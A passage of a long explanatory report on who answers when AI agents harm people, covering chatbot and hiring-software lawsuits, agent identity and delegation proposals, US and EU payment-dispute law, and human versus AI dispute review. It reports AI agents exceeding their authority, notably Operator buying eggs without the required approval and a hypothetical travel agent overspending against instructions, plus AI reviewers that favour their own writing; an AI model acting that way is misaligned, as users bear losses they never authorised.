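Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot and lost. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother died in November 2022. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket date. But Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel, according to another page on its website, and it refused the refund.

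In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of the site against another.

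Two features of the case limit how far it helps other people. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, which a bystander wouldn't have. Moffatt had also kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, whereas someone harmed by an agent they never saw has nothing to save. However, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure for the reduced fare partly because Air Canada was best placed to provide the real figure and hadn't. A similar rule would help people when a deployer withholds an agent's log.

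The decision doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers still treat it as a useful guide. For example, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) says that South African courts could plausibly follow the decision's reasoning, though none has yet reported such a case.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software supplier can also be held liable. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's tools rejected him for 80 to 100 jobs, sometimes in emails sent in the middle of the night. In July 2024 the judge let him argue that Workday was the employers' legal agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. According to the law firm Proskauer, she reasoned that employers had allegedly handed over their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interviews, and that it didn't matter that software did the rejecting. A supplier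 of spreadsheet software would not be a legal agent, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to discriminate, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

A June 2026 ruling went further, holding that under California law Workday could be directly liable for its own discrimination even if the employer using its software wasn't, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday says it made none of the decisions. It has asked the judge not to let applicants sue as a class and to break up the group bringing the age claim, with a hearing set for 9 March 2027. Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants challenge neutral practices that disadvantage older people. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the California district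 court hearing Mobley's case rejected it in 2017.

Neither case would help the tenant much. Unlike Moffatt, she didn't rely on a false statement, and mistaken identity isn't usually discrimination. Since January 2026, a Californian law, AB 316, has stopped companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm. But the law only removes a defence, so she would still need a legal claim against someone.

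The landlord would probably have to argue that the bank was negligent, and he might lose even if a court accepted that the bank owed him a duty. Negligence requires a lack of reasonable care, and an agent may harm strangers even when everyone has been careful. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* therefore questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for judging such harm.

Another approach is to hold responsible whoever runs the platform where the harm happened. Friesen (2026) reports in *Who answers for an AI trade that goes wrong* that FAIR Canada, which represents investors' interests, thinks a brokerage should be responsible for AI on its platform even if the customer brought the tool. This would give a harmed customer one obvious place to complain. The brokerage might object that it neither chose nor tested the tool, and might ban customers' agents altogether.

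### Agent identifiers and authenticated delegation

Several technical proposals would make it easier to trace an agent's action to someone responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each *instance*, or running copy of an agent, an identifier linked to information such as past incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance records. The identifier could also list other instances that this one had created. If the letting company's agent had passed the false eviction to helpers it created, an investigator could use that list to find them. An unrelated agent that had only read the note would be harder to trace.

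*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes *identity binding*, which links an agent or its actions to a verified person or company. The paper compares it to a car's number plate. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it when needed, for example for legal action. This would help a bystander who knows that an agent acted but not whose agent it was.

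*Authenticated delegation* adds proof of what the agent had permission to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a user issues a digitally signed credential. A website can then check that its visitor is an AI agent acting for a particular person and that this person has permitted the action. The scheme extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards for logging in and for letting one application use an account in another.

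Companies have started to build parts of this. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists systems from Google, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe, mainly for payments by a user's own agent. It proposes checking an agent's authority again immediately before each action takes effect, so an out-of-date permission wouldn't be enough to authorize the action. Even an up-to-date permission can be too broad. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review from November, contrasts the coarse permissions in common standards with research proposals that tie authority to a specific operation.

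| Proposal | What it would repair | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | People can specify which agent they are complaining about | Someone who never learns that an agent acted |
| Links between instances | An investigator can follow an error to an agent's helpers | Copies in unrelated agents' notes |
| Identity binding | A stranger can find a person or company to approach | Whether that person or company owes the stranger anything |
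| Authenticated delegation | A website can reject an action that the user didn't permit | Harm from an action that the user did permit |
| Rollback | Someone can undo certain actions | A flat that has gone to another tenant |

Identifiers and shared credentials are useful only if other companies recognise them, but Chan and colleagues note that rollback can help even if few companies adopt it. For example, a bank could build a quicker way to lift mistaken freezes without waiting for a common standard.

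The bank customer would gain little from the other proposals. He already knows which bank froze his account, and a signed credential would only prove that the bank had authorised its agent to freeze it. The tenant would gain more if the refusal email carried an identifier, since she could use it to ask for the record of that search. The letting company would then find it harder to say it couldn't find the case, although the identifier wouldn't show that the agent had matched her to the wrong person.

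Better identification could also let companies exclude agents that people want to use. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon accounts because Amazon hadn't authorised its access, even though the account holders had asked it to shop there. The case was before an appeals court in June, according to PYMNTS. If the ruling stands, websites that can reliably recognise agents will find it easier to block them.

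## Who pays when your own AI agent buys or pays for the wrong thing?

In the United States, someone whose AI agent buys the wrong thing may have to bear the whole loss. Federal law limits an account holder's losses when somebody else pays from the account without permission, but the limit generally doesn't apply if the account holder gave that person access. Courts and regulators haven't yet decided whether using an AI agent counts as giving someone access.

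Suppose the traveller had also told her agent to spend less than $400, but it used her debit card to pay $620 for the non-refundable Saturday ticket instead of a refundable Friday one.

Agents have already made purchases their users didn't want. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had failed, because Operator was supposed to get the user's approval before buying anything.

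### Disputing a debit card payment

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 covers debit card payments and most electronic transfers from personal bank accounts, and Regulation E contains the detailed rules. Banks must investigate certain errors that customers report, including an *unauthorised transfer*, which is a payment made without the account holder's authority.

The traveller has 60 days to report the payment after the bank sends the first statement showing it. She can report it by phone, but the bank can require her to confirm the report in writing within 10 business days.

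The bank normally has 10 business days to decide. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for most debit card purchases, but only if it credits the traveller's account within the first 10 business days and lets her use the money. It may hold back $50 of this provisional credit if it reasonably believes the payment was unauthorised. She would therefore have at least $570 of her $620 back during the extra time.

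If the bank finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. If it finds none, it must explain its findings in writing and, if she asks, give her copies of the documents it relied on. It can then take back the provisional credit.

Provisional credit protects people well when the bank needs time to establish the facts. The traveller's dispute is mostly about the law, so a bank that treats every purchase by an agent as authorised could reject her claim within days and never credit her account.

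If the traveller sues, the bank must prove that the payment was authorised. This rule is valuable to someone who has never heard of the merchant, but less so to the traveller, because the bank may only need to show that she gave the agent access to her account, which she doesn't deny.

### Is the limit $50 or nothing?

Under Regulation E, customers who report an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it can lose at most $50, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks. The paper puts the limit at $500 for customers who miss that deadline but report within 60 days. Summaries of the regulation often give the maximum loss as $50.

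But Regulation E ties both of those limits to the loss or theft of an "access device", which CFPB rules define as "a card, code, or other means of access to a consumer's account". The traveller still has her card, and nobody stole her password. The procedures federal examiners use to check banks list a customer's liability in that situation as zero if she reports the payment within 60 days of the statement.

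The Act's wording doesn't tie the $50 limit to a loss or theft, so a bank might try to charge her that much. If the payment was unauthorised, she should lose nothing, or at most $50. The difference matters more for small purchases. If Fowler had paid for his eggs by debit card, he would have had to pay the entire $31.43 bill under a $50 limit.

A customer who misses the 60-day deadline can lose more, because she may have to bear any later unauthorised payments that the bank can show a timely report would have prevented. If an agent signed its user up for an unwanted monthly service and she never read her statements, those payments could add up to a large sum.

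### Paying by credit card instead

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cover credit cards. A customer who disputes a charge in writing can withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates, so she doesn't need a provisional credit.

| | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report an error | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | 60 days after the issuer sends the statement |
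| Time to resolve it | 10 business days, or up to 45 or 90 days with provisional credit | Two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days |
| Who has the money meanwhile | The bank for up to 10 business days, then usually the customer | The customer |
| Who must prove authority | The bank | The card issuer |
| Customer's greatest loss if the payment was unauthorised and reported in time | Nothing if no access device was lost or stolen, though the Act's wording may allow $50 | $50, or nothing if someone ordered online using only the details on the card |

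If the traveller had used a credit card, waiting for an answer would be easier, but she might be less likely to win. The test under Regulation E is whether whoever made the payment had "actual authority". Under Regulation Z, a charge is also authorised if that person had "apparent authority", meaning the customer's own conduct made someone else reasonably believe the person had permission. An airline that receives an order from the traveller's account, with her stored card, has good reason to believe she permitted it.

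Under Regulation Z, a billing error also includes a charge for something the customer didn't accept. The traveller could argue that she never accepted a Saturday ticket, but the airline would reply that her agent accepted it for her.

### Did she give her card to another person?

Regulation E, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. Even then, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer "furnished the access device" to the person who initiated it, unless she had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised.

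Banks can use this exception to make a straightforward argument. A stored card or a login is a means of access, and the traveller gave it to the company that runs her agent. The official commentary on Regulation E says that a consumer is fully liable if she gives her card to someone, such as a relative, who then exceeds the authority she gave. *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims*, from the US debit card network SHAZAM, describes a friend who borrows your card to buy one missing ingredient and adds a few things for himself. Under the commentary, your bank doesn't owe you for the extras. An agent that spends $620 instead of $400 has done much the same.

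The traveller might answer that an agent isn't a "person". Regulation E, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", and software is neither. If only people and organisations can receive an access device, entering hers into a program doesn't count as giving it to anyone.

That argument can easily backfire. The definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that "a person other than the consumer" initiated it. If the agent isn't a person, a court might decide that the traveller made the payment herself with a faulty tool, and that it was therefore not unauthorised.

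She would do better to accept that the company behind the agent made the payment but deny giving it her access device. That denial would be hard to sustain if she had typed her bank password into the agent. It would be more plausible if the agent had used a digital token that worked only for purchases under $400, because she could say that she had given the company permission for one kind of purchase and not a means of access to her account. No court has ruled on this argument in a case involving an AI agent.

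She could also appeal to the Act's purpose, since Congress passed it mainly to protect consumers. A person who lends a card to a friend can judge whether the friend is trustworthy and ask for the money back, but few people can judge how reliably an agent follows instructions. However, a bank knows no more about a customer's private instructions to an agent than about her instructions to a friend, and the commentary makes her liable for what the friend spends.

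When an agent makes a mistake, the banks' reading of the current text seems better. Their case is much weaker if a criminal takes control of the agent or steals the login from the company that runs the agent. The customer never gave the criminal anything, and under the commentary, a transfer is already unauthorised if someone obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud.

### What the traveller could lose

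Even if the traveller persuades a court that she didn't furnish an access device, she still has to show that she received no benefit. She has a ticket, though not one she wanted, and a bank could argue that she got something of value for her $620, especially if she flies on Saturday. Fowler had the same problem because he received a dozen eggs.

| How a court sees the payment | Her loss |
|---|---|
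| The agent's provider made it, and she had given the provider her access device | $620 |
| She made it herself with a faulty tool | $620 |
| The provider made it without authority, but the ticket was a benefit to her | Probably $620 |
| The provider made it without authority, she hadn't given it her access device, and the ticket was useless to her | Nothing, or at most $50 |

Many people would think it fair for her to pay the $400 she agreed to and recover the other $220. Regulation E has no rule for splitting a payment like that. She still needs to travel on Friday. If a suitable ticket costs $390, she will have spent $1,010 on a trip she wanted to make for less than $400.

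### The banks' new terms

Several large US banks changed their terms in late 2026 so that customers bear the losses their AI agents cause. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises changes that took effect on 24 November. If a customer uses another company's AI tool, requests made through it "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank can also block some of these tools.

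Wells Fargo had already applied a similar rule to people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for transactions by anyone they appoint to use their account, "including those you did not want or intend". It also lists a username and password as an access device, which fits the banks' reading of Regulation E.

The November terms add a requirement that customers withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and show it to the bank on request, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. Customers remain responsible until the bank has been told. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove that she told an agent to stop but it carried on by itself.

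Other banks made similar changes within a few weeks, as Colliander describes:

- JPMorgan Chase's terms of 27 October forbid third parties to log in with a customer's details. A customer who lets an outside AI in anyway accepts all the losses, including those from things the agent wasn't meant to do.
- Citi's terms make customers responsible even if the AI tool leaks their login details or a hacker takes it over. They don't apply to Citi's own agents.
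- PNC changed its terms in the same week as Citi, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

California is examining whether major banks are unfairly making customers bear losses caused by AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), published on 8 December.

### Can a bank make customers give up the limit?

The EFTA forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under the Act. In 2021, the CFPB answered banks' questions about unauthorised transfers and said that a bank can't rely on a term that removes Regulation E's protection from customers who share their account information with a third party. Whether a customer authorised the third party to make payments depends on the regulation, not on the bank's agreement.

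For a consumer's debit card or bank account, the waiver ban means that Regulation E determines whether an agent's mistake counts as authorised, regardless of the banks' new terms. If the regulation already treats the mistake as authorised, the traveller has no right to waive, so the terms take nothing from her. If it treats the mistake as unauthorised, the terms can't change that.

According to Colliander, the terms of both Wells Fargo and JPMorgan apply only as far as the law allows. This qualification probably helps the banks in court, but few customers will know what the law allows. A customer who reads that she uses an agent at her own risk may never report a payment that the bank would have had to refund.

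Citi's term on hacking looks the hardest to defend. Under Regulation E, carelessness doesn't increase a customer's liability. The official commentary applies this even to someone who writes her PIN on a debit card that is then stolen, so a customer whose AI tool leaked her password would seem to deserve the same protection.

Wells Fargo's demand for proof is harder to judge. Under Regulation E, a customer is expected to tell the bank when she no longer wants someone to make payments from her account, so the bank can reasonably ask whether she did. But the regulation doesn't require her to prove that she also switched off the agent's access with its provider. If the bank refused a refund because she couldn't, it would arguably be adding a condition to a legal right.

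Courts may take a long time to settle these questions. Wells Fargo's agreement requires arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions, so a customer with a $620 claim would usually have to arbitrate it individually, and the arbitrator's decision wouldn't bind other banks. Regulators such as those in California could get an answer sooner by challenging the terms or publishing their own view of Regulation E.

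### Why banks don't want to bear the loss

A bank often can't tell when a customer gives an agent access or takes it away. Wells Fargo told the trade newspaper American Banker that customers can do both outside the bank's systems, Colliander reports. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may be able to see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. If banks had to refund every purchase that broke an instruction, a dishonest customer could claim a refund for any purchase she regretted by inventing an instruction it broke.

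Banks also didn't build these agents and can't inspect them. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that regulators routinely examine banks, and that banks must test and monitor the models they use in areas such as credit and fraud. Many companies that develop AI agents face no such examinations. If a popular agent develops a fault, thousands of customers could dispute the same mistaken purchase at once, far more than banks designed their dispute systems to handle.

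These are good reasons not to make banks pay for everything, but weaker reasons to make customers pay, since the traveller can't inspect the agent either. A bank at least has fraud specialists and can spread the cost over millions of accounts.

Banks also have a commercial interest in keeping outside agents away. Colliander notes that agents could move customers' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest, which would make it more expensive for banks to attract deposits. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that banks are locking out other companies' agents while building their own.

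### Claiming from the agent's provider

The company that runs the agent is the obvious one to pay, because its product made the mistake. If a human travel agent had ignored the traveller's instructions, she could demand compensation, because human agents owe their clients duties of care and obedience. It isn't clear that software, or the company behind it, owes its users the same duties, and participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium on payments by AI agents disagreed about this.

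The traveller might instead claim that the agent was a defective product or that its provider broke a contract. But the provider wrote the contract, and she probably accepted it without reading it. Many online services also require arbitration and forbid class actions. Participants in the symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims in these circumstances, and few would hire a lawyer over a $620 ticket.

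### Chargebacks

A *chargeback* reverses a card payment under the card network's rules. It is separate from a customer's legal rights, and the money usually comes from the merchant instead of the bank.

A dispute begins when the customer complains to the bank that issued her card. That bank chooses one of the card network's dispute categories and sends the claim to the merchant's bank, which takes the money back from the merchant. The merchant can accept the claim or send evidence that the charge was valid. If the two banks still disagree, the card network can decide.

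The categories include fraud, goods that never arrived, cancelled purchases and processing errors. None obviously fits an agent that ignored an instruction. The airline supplied the ticket the agent ordered, at the advertised price, and presumably stated that it was non-refundable. The traveller would probably have to claim that the purchase was unauthorised, and the airline could answer with evidence that the order came from her account and used her stored card.

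Visa, Mastercard and other networks promise customers that they won't pay anything for unauthorised transactions, even where the law would allow them to be charged up to $50. But this promise doesn't help the traveller if the network considers her agent's purchase authorised.

If she did win a chargeback, the airline would lose $620 on an order that looked genuine. It could sometimes resell the seat, but a shop that had already delivered the eggs could rarely resell them. Merchants who often lose money this way have a reason to refuse orders from agents.

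A user could also lose the right to a chargeback if her agent chooses a different way to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may use new payment systems that have no chargeback rules, including ones based on cryptocurrency. The traveller might save a few dollars on the fare and only learn that she couldn't request a chargeback when something went wrong.

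### The contract with the airline

She might also try to cancel her contract with the airline. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law under which "electronic agents" can make a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The traveller therefore can't escape the contract just because she never saw the booking.

The UETA does let people undo some mistakes. Suppose the traveller had booked on the airline's website herself and clicked Saturday by accident. She could cancel if the website had given her no chance to prevent or correct the error, as long as she told the airline promptly, followed its reasonable instructions for returning the ticket and hadn't benefited from it. The airline couldn't remove this right in its terms.

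The rule covers a person's mistake in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it doesn't fit her actual case, in which she gave the right instruction and her own agent made the mistake. Most airline websites also show a summary before payment, so the airline could argue that it offered a chance to correct the booking, even though only her agent saw the summary.

Where this rule doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake applies under the UETA. A court is most likely to cancel a contract because of one side's mistake if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. An airline wouldn't normally know that a customer wanted to fly on Friday, but it might if her agent had sent the airline her instructions.

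The UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, but they add that advances in AI might let future programs act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. A court that still saw the traveller's agent as a tool would probably hold her to the ticket purchase. It might also be more willing to find, under Regulation E, that she had made the payment herself.

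### Signed purchase mandates

One way to settle what the traveller asked for is to have her sign her instructions in a form other companies can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies authenticated delegation to purchases, using digitally signed records called *mandates*.

As Google described it at launch, an *intent mandate* records what the user wants and any limits, such as a maximum price. A *cart mandate* records the exact items and price. If the user is present, she approves the cart herself. Otherwise, she signs the intent mandate in advance, and the agent completes the purchase when it finds something that meets her conditions. A third record, sent to the card network and the bank, shows that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

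The traveller's records might look like this:

| | Intent mandate | Cart |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Friday | Saturday |
| Price | Under $400 | $620 |
| Refundable | Yes | No |

Anyone comparing the two could see that the agent had broken all three conditions. She wouldn't have to persuade the bank that she remembered her instruction correctly, and a dishonest customer couldn't invent one afterwards. This would address the banks' complaint that they can't see what a shopper authorised.

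Visa and Mastercard announced Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay in April 2025. Both schemes replace the card number with a token for a particular agent. Visa's lets users set spending limits and conditions, and sends Visa information about the purchase so that it can enforce them and help resolve disputes. A token limited to $400 could have stopped the traveller's payment, which would have helped her more than evidence. Refundability is harder to check than price, because the airline has to state it in a form that the network can read.

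A mandate can also count against the person who signed it. If the agent misunderstood the traveller and wrote "under $700" in the intent mandate, and she approved it without reading it carefully, the record would show that she had authorised a $620 ticket. Her original message would then be better evidence of what she wanted than the mandate, so companies should keep both.

Better evidence also leaves the question about Regulation E unresolved. Even with a perfect record that the agent exceeded its authority, the traveller may be in the same position as someone whose friend overspent on her card, and the commentary makes that cardholder fully liable. Mandates would protect the traveller only if a regulator, a court or the card networks treated a payment outside a signed mandate as unauthorised. Otherwise, the mandate would still be useful in a claim against the agent's provider.

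### How EU law differs

The EU's second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer must report the payment without undue delay after noticing it, and within 13 months at the latest.

The directive doesn't have Regulation E's exception for people who give someone else their access device. A bank can still refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent with her login details, so a European who typed her password into an unknown agent could bear the full loss. In the United States, a bank couldn't refuse the refund because of her negligence, but it could argue that she had authorised the agent.

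European banks must also usually make customers confirm an online payment in a way tied to its exact amount and recipient. If the traveller's bank had asked her to approve €620 on her phone, she could have stopped the purchase. This requirement has exceptions, including some payments that a merchant takes from a stored card.

She may be able to get a refund for a payment made through a merchant even if it was authorised. She has eight weeks to ask her bank for one if she hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. The bank then has 10 business days to refund her or explain its refusal. A €620 charge after an instruction to spend less than €400 could meet this test, but a Saturday ticket for €390 wouldn't.

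## Who should review a dispute, a person or another AI?

An AI system could safely grant many disputes by itself, but a person should usually decide before a company rejects one. That person needs the authority to reverse the original decision, access to the evidence and enough time to read it, or they may simply approve what the AI decided.

### What a human reviewer needs

A person can consider evidence that the original system couldn't use, such as the builder's invoice, and can be held responsible for the result. Running the same agent again on the same evidence is a poor substitute because it would probably repeat the mistake, as it did in most of the hypothetical reruns of the tenant's case.

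*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for real oversight. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases it got wrong. When they decide, they need to know the system's confidence level, its limits and what drove its output. Overriding it must not hurt their careers, as it easily could if their employer judges them by how many cases they close.

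Whoever reviews the tenant's dispute would have to see the court record itself, because an agent's note that she "has an eviction" would only repeat the error. The reviewer also needs time. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on each default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't answered a claim, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Four minutes may be enough to compare the tenant's address with the one on the eviction record, but not to read a building contract and phone the builder.

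### The Uber and Ola rulings

The GDPR's right to human intervention applies only to decisions that are solely automated, so a company has a reason to say that a person was involved. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined such a claim in one of three linked judgments about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that software had flagged the drivers and that two members of its risk team had then made the decisions, following protocols that required them to consider other facts too. A lower court accepted these reviews as genuine, but a higher court disagreed for three of the drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber hadn't shown how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted those drivers or let them give their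 side. Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers, quotes the ruling as saying that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. The interview made it plausible that a person had really taken part, but it didn't show that the person had decided correctly.

The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified refusing to explain the decisions. The Ola judgment was about access to information, including a "fraud probability score" and how the company allocated journeys. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court required information complete enough for drivers to understand or challenge a decision. But in October 2023 a district court found that Uber hadn't complied with the appeal court's order for two drivers, and it owed €584,000 in penalties,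 according to the drivers' union ADCU.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The authority found that Uber had, with no human involvement, suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or removed others for low ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022. Uber plans to appeal and says it never automated permanent removals, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

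### How often do reviewers defer to a machine?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Its measured strength differs widely between experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people in the United States screened job applicants online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two white candidates and two from another racial group were about equally qualified, while the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without AI advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When a simulated AI recommended only the white or only the non-white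 candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. The advice influenced even people who rated it as poor.

These participants weren't professional recruiters, and the candidates were so similar that following the advice didn't mean choosing a worse one. The result raises concern about disputes in which the evidence is evenly balanced. It is less relevant to the tenant, who can give a reviewer proof that the eviction isn't hers.

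Professionals deferred to AI far less in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The 1,411 participants worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times and was paid according to how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

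People can be wrong to overrule a machine, but they can also fail to challenge a biased one. Participants in one study followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, and the discriminatory AI shifted their choices against women. In follow-up interviews, they saw their role as representing their employer and didn't seem willing to challenge its guidelines. This is a concern for disputes because the reviewer usually works for the company that made the decision.

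Expertise only partly protects human reviewers from being misled by AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

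People may resist bad advice better if they commit to an answer before seeing it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification and then received advice, and they switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. The task was too different from the others to prove that the order made the difference, but committing to an answer first takes little effort.

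Blind review is harder to apply to disputes, because a reviewer who receives one already knows that the agent decided against the person. The letting company could avoid this by mixing disputed applications with undisputed ones and hiding the agent's decisions until the reviewer has decided.

Frequent overrides don't prove that reviewers are doing well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in recent studies often overrode algorithms. One study found that some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Another found that a defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

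### The case for automated review

Kroo Bank's security system restricted a customer's account at 3.20am. An AI reviewer could read an invoice at that hour and lift a mistaken freeze before the rent is due. It would also be cheap enough to check every refusal, including those nobody disputes. It could apply one standard to everyone, although the two older models tested as judges sometimes gave different verdicts on identical cases.

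An AI reviewer can also be too deferential. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents* gave AI agents false findings after they had stated a view, and how much they deferred depended on the source named for the findings. Although this was a pilot study, a company could reasonably avoid telling its reviewing AI that "the fraud system" had already found the payment suspicious.

The best-known AI system for deciding disputes is the American Arbitration Association's "AI arbitrator", which handles two-party construction disputes argued only through documents. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, both sides submit their claims and evidence, then check that the AI has summarised them accurately. The AI analyses the case and proposes an outcome. A human arbitrator reviews the proposal, makes any changes and issues the award.

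The American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20% to 25%. But the system hadn't issued any awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so these figures can't come from awards in real cases. They also don't measure accuracy. The human arbitrator faces the same temptation to defer as the people in the experiments, since approving a finished draft is less work than rewriting it.

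Other systems only help people review. The tool in the default judgment research flags legal requirements that a case may not meet and points to the relevant documents, but a person decides. Pullen, a law student, suggests that AI could do similar work for credit disputes by telling people what evidence they need and passing unusual cases to staff. This seems better than replacing the reviewer, because a reviewer who finds the right page quickly has more of those four minutes to think about it.

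### When AI also writes the disputes

Writing a dispute used to take effort, which discouraged both honest and dishonest people. AI removes much of that effort. The CFPB attributes its record complaint volume partly to "AI tools" that may act as an individual's agent and partly to social media influencers who encourage their followers to complain. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

Health insurance appeals could grow in the same way. A patient can give a chatbot the refusal letter and get a draft appeal within minutes, though a doctor should check any medical claims in it. Patients appealed under 1% of marketplace refusals in 2024. If AI drafting raised that share to 5%, insurers would receive about 4.25 million appeals a year, 16 times the 2024 number. Many of those appeals might deserve to succeed, but insurers would have to hire many more reviewers or automate the work.

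Chatbots also make good writing a worse guide to whether a claim is genuine. Pullen writes that bureaus commonly dismiss disputes as frivolous unless they are professionally drafted, which puts people with little money or education at a disadvantage. A chatbot can help these people write their disputes, but it can make an invented claim look just as professional.

If an AI also reviews the disputes, it may favour letters it wrote itself. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models preferred CVs they had written. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people with human-written CVs. If this carries over to disputes, the tenant's chances could depend on which chatbot she used to write her letter. A company could reduce the risk by extracting the facts and evidence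 from each letter and having the AI assess only those.

### Filters that reject honest disputes

As disputes increase, companies will probably filter them. In a hypothetical example, a credit bureau receives 10,000 disputes, and its filter rejects 90% of the false ones but also 10% of the honest ones.

| | Honest disputes | False disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Rejected by the filter | 400 | 5,400 |
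| Passed to a reviewer | 3,600 | 600 |

The filter has rejected 400 people with honest claims, even though about 93% of the disputes it rejected are false. If half of the honest people used an AI tool whose wording resembles the false disputes, and the filter rejected 40% of those users' disputes, the number of honest people rejected would rise to 1,000. The bureau won't notice unless someone checks a sample of the rejected disputes.

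Identity checks have a similar weakness. They can stop strangers from changing someone's file, but TransUnion told Rebecca Sheppard that it didn't believe her dispute came from her. The CFPB now plans to check complainants' addresses, and is considering a new category for complaints from users who appear to be abusing the process. Someone who has just moved or has no fixed address could fail an address check. If a company compares the address with its own records, the tenant could fail because her file contains the stranger's address, which is the kind of error she needs to dispute.

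### California's route from a chatbot to a person

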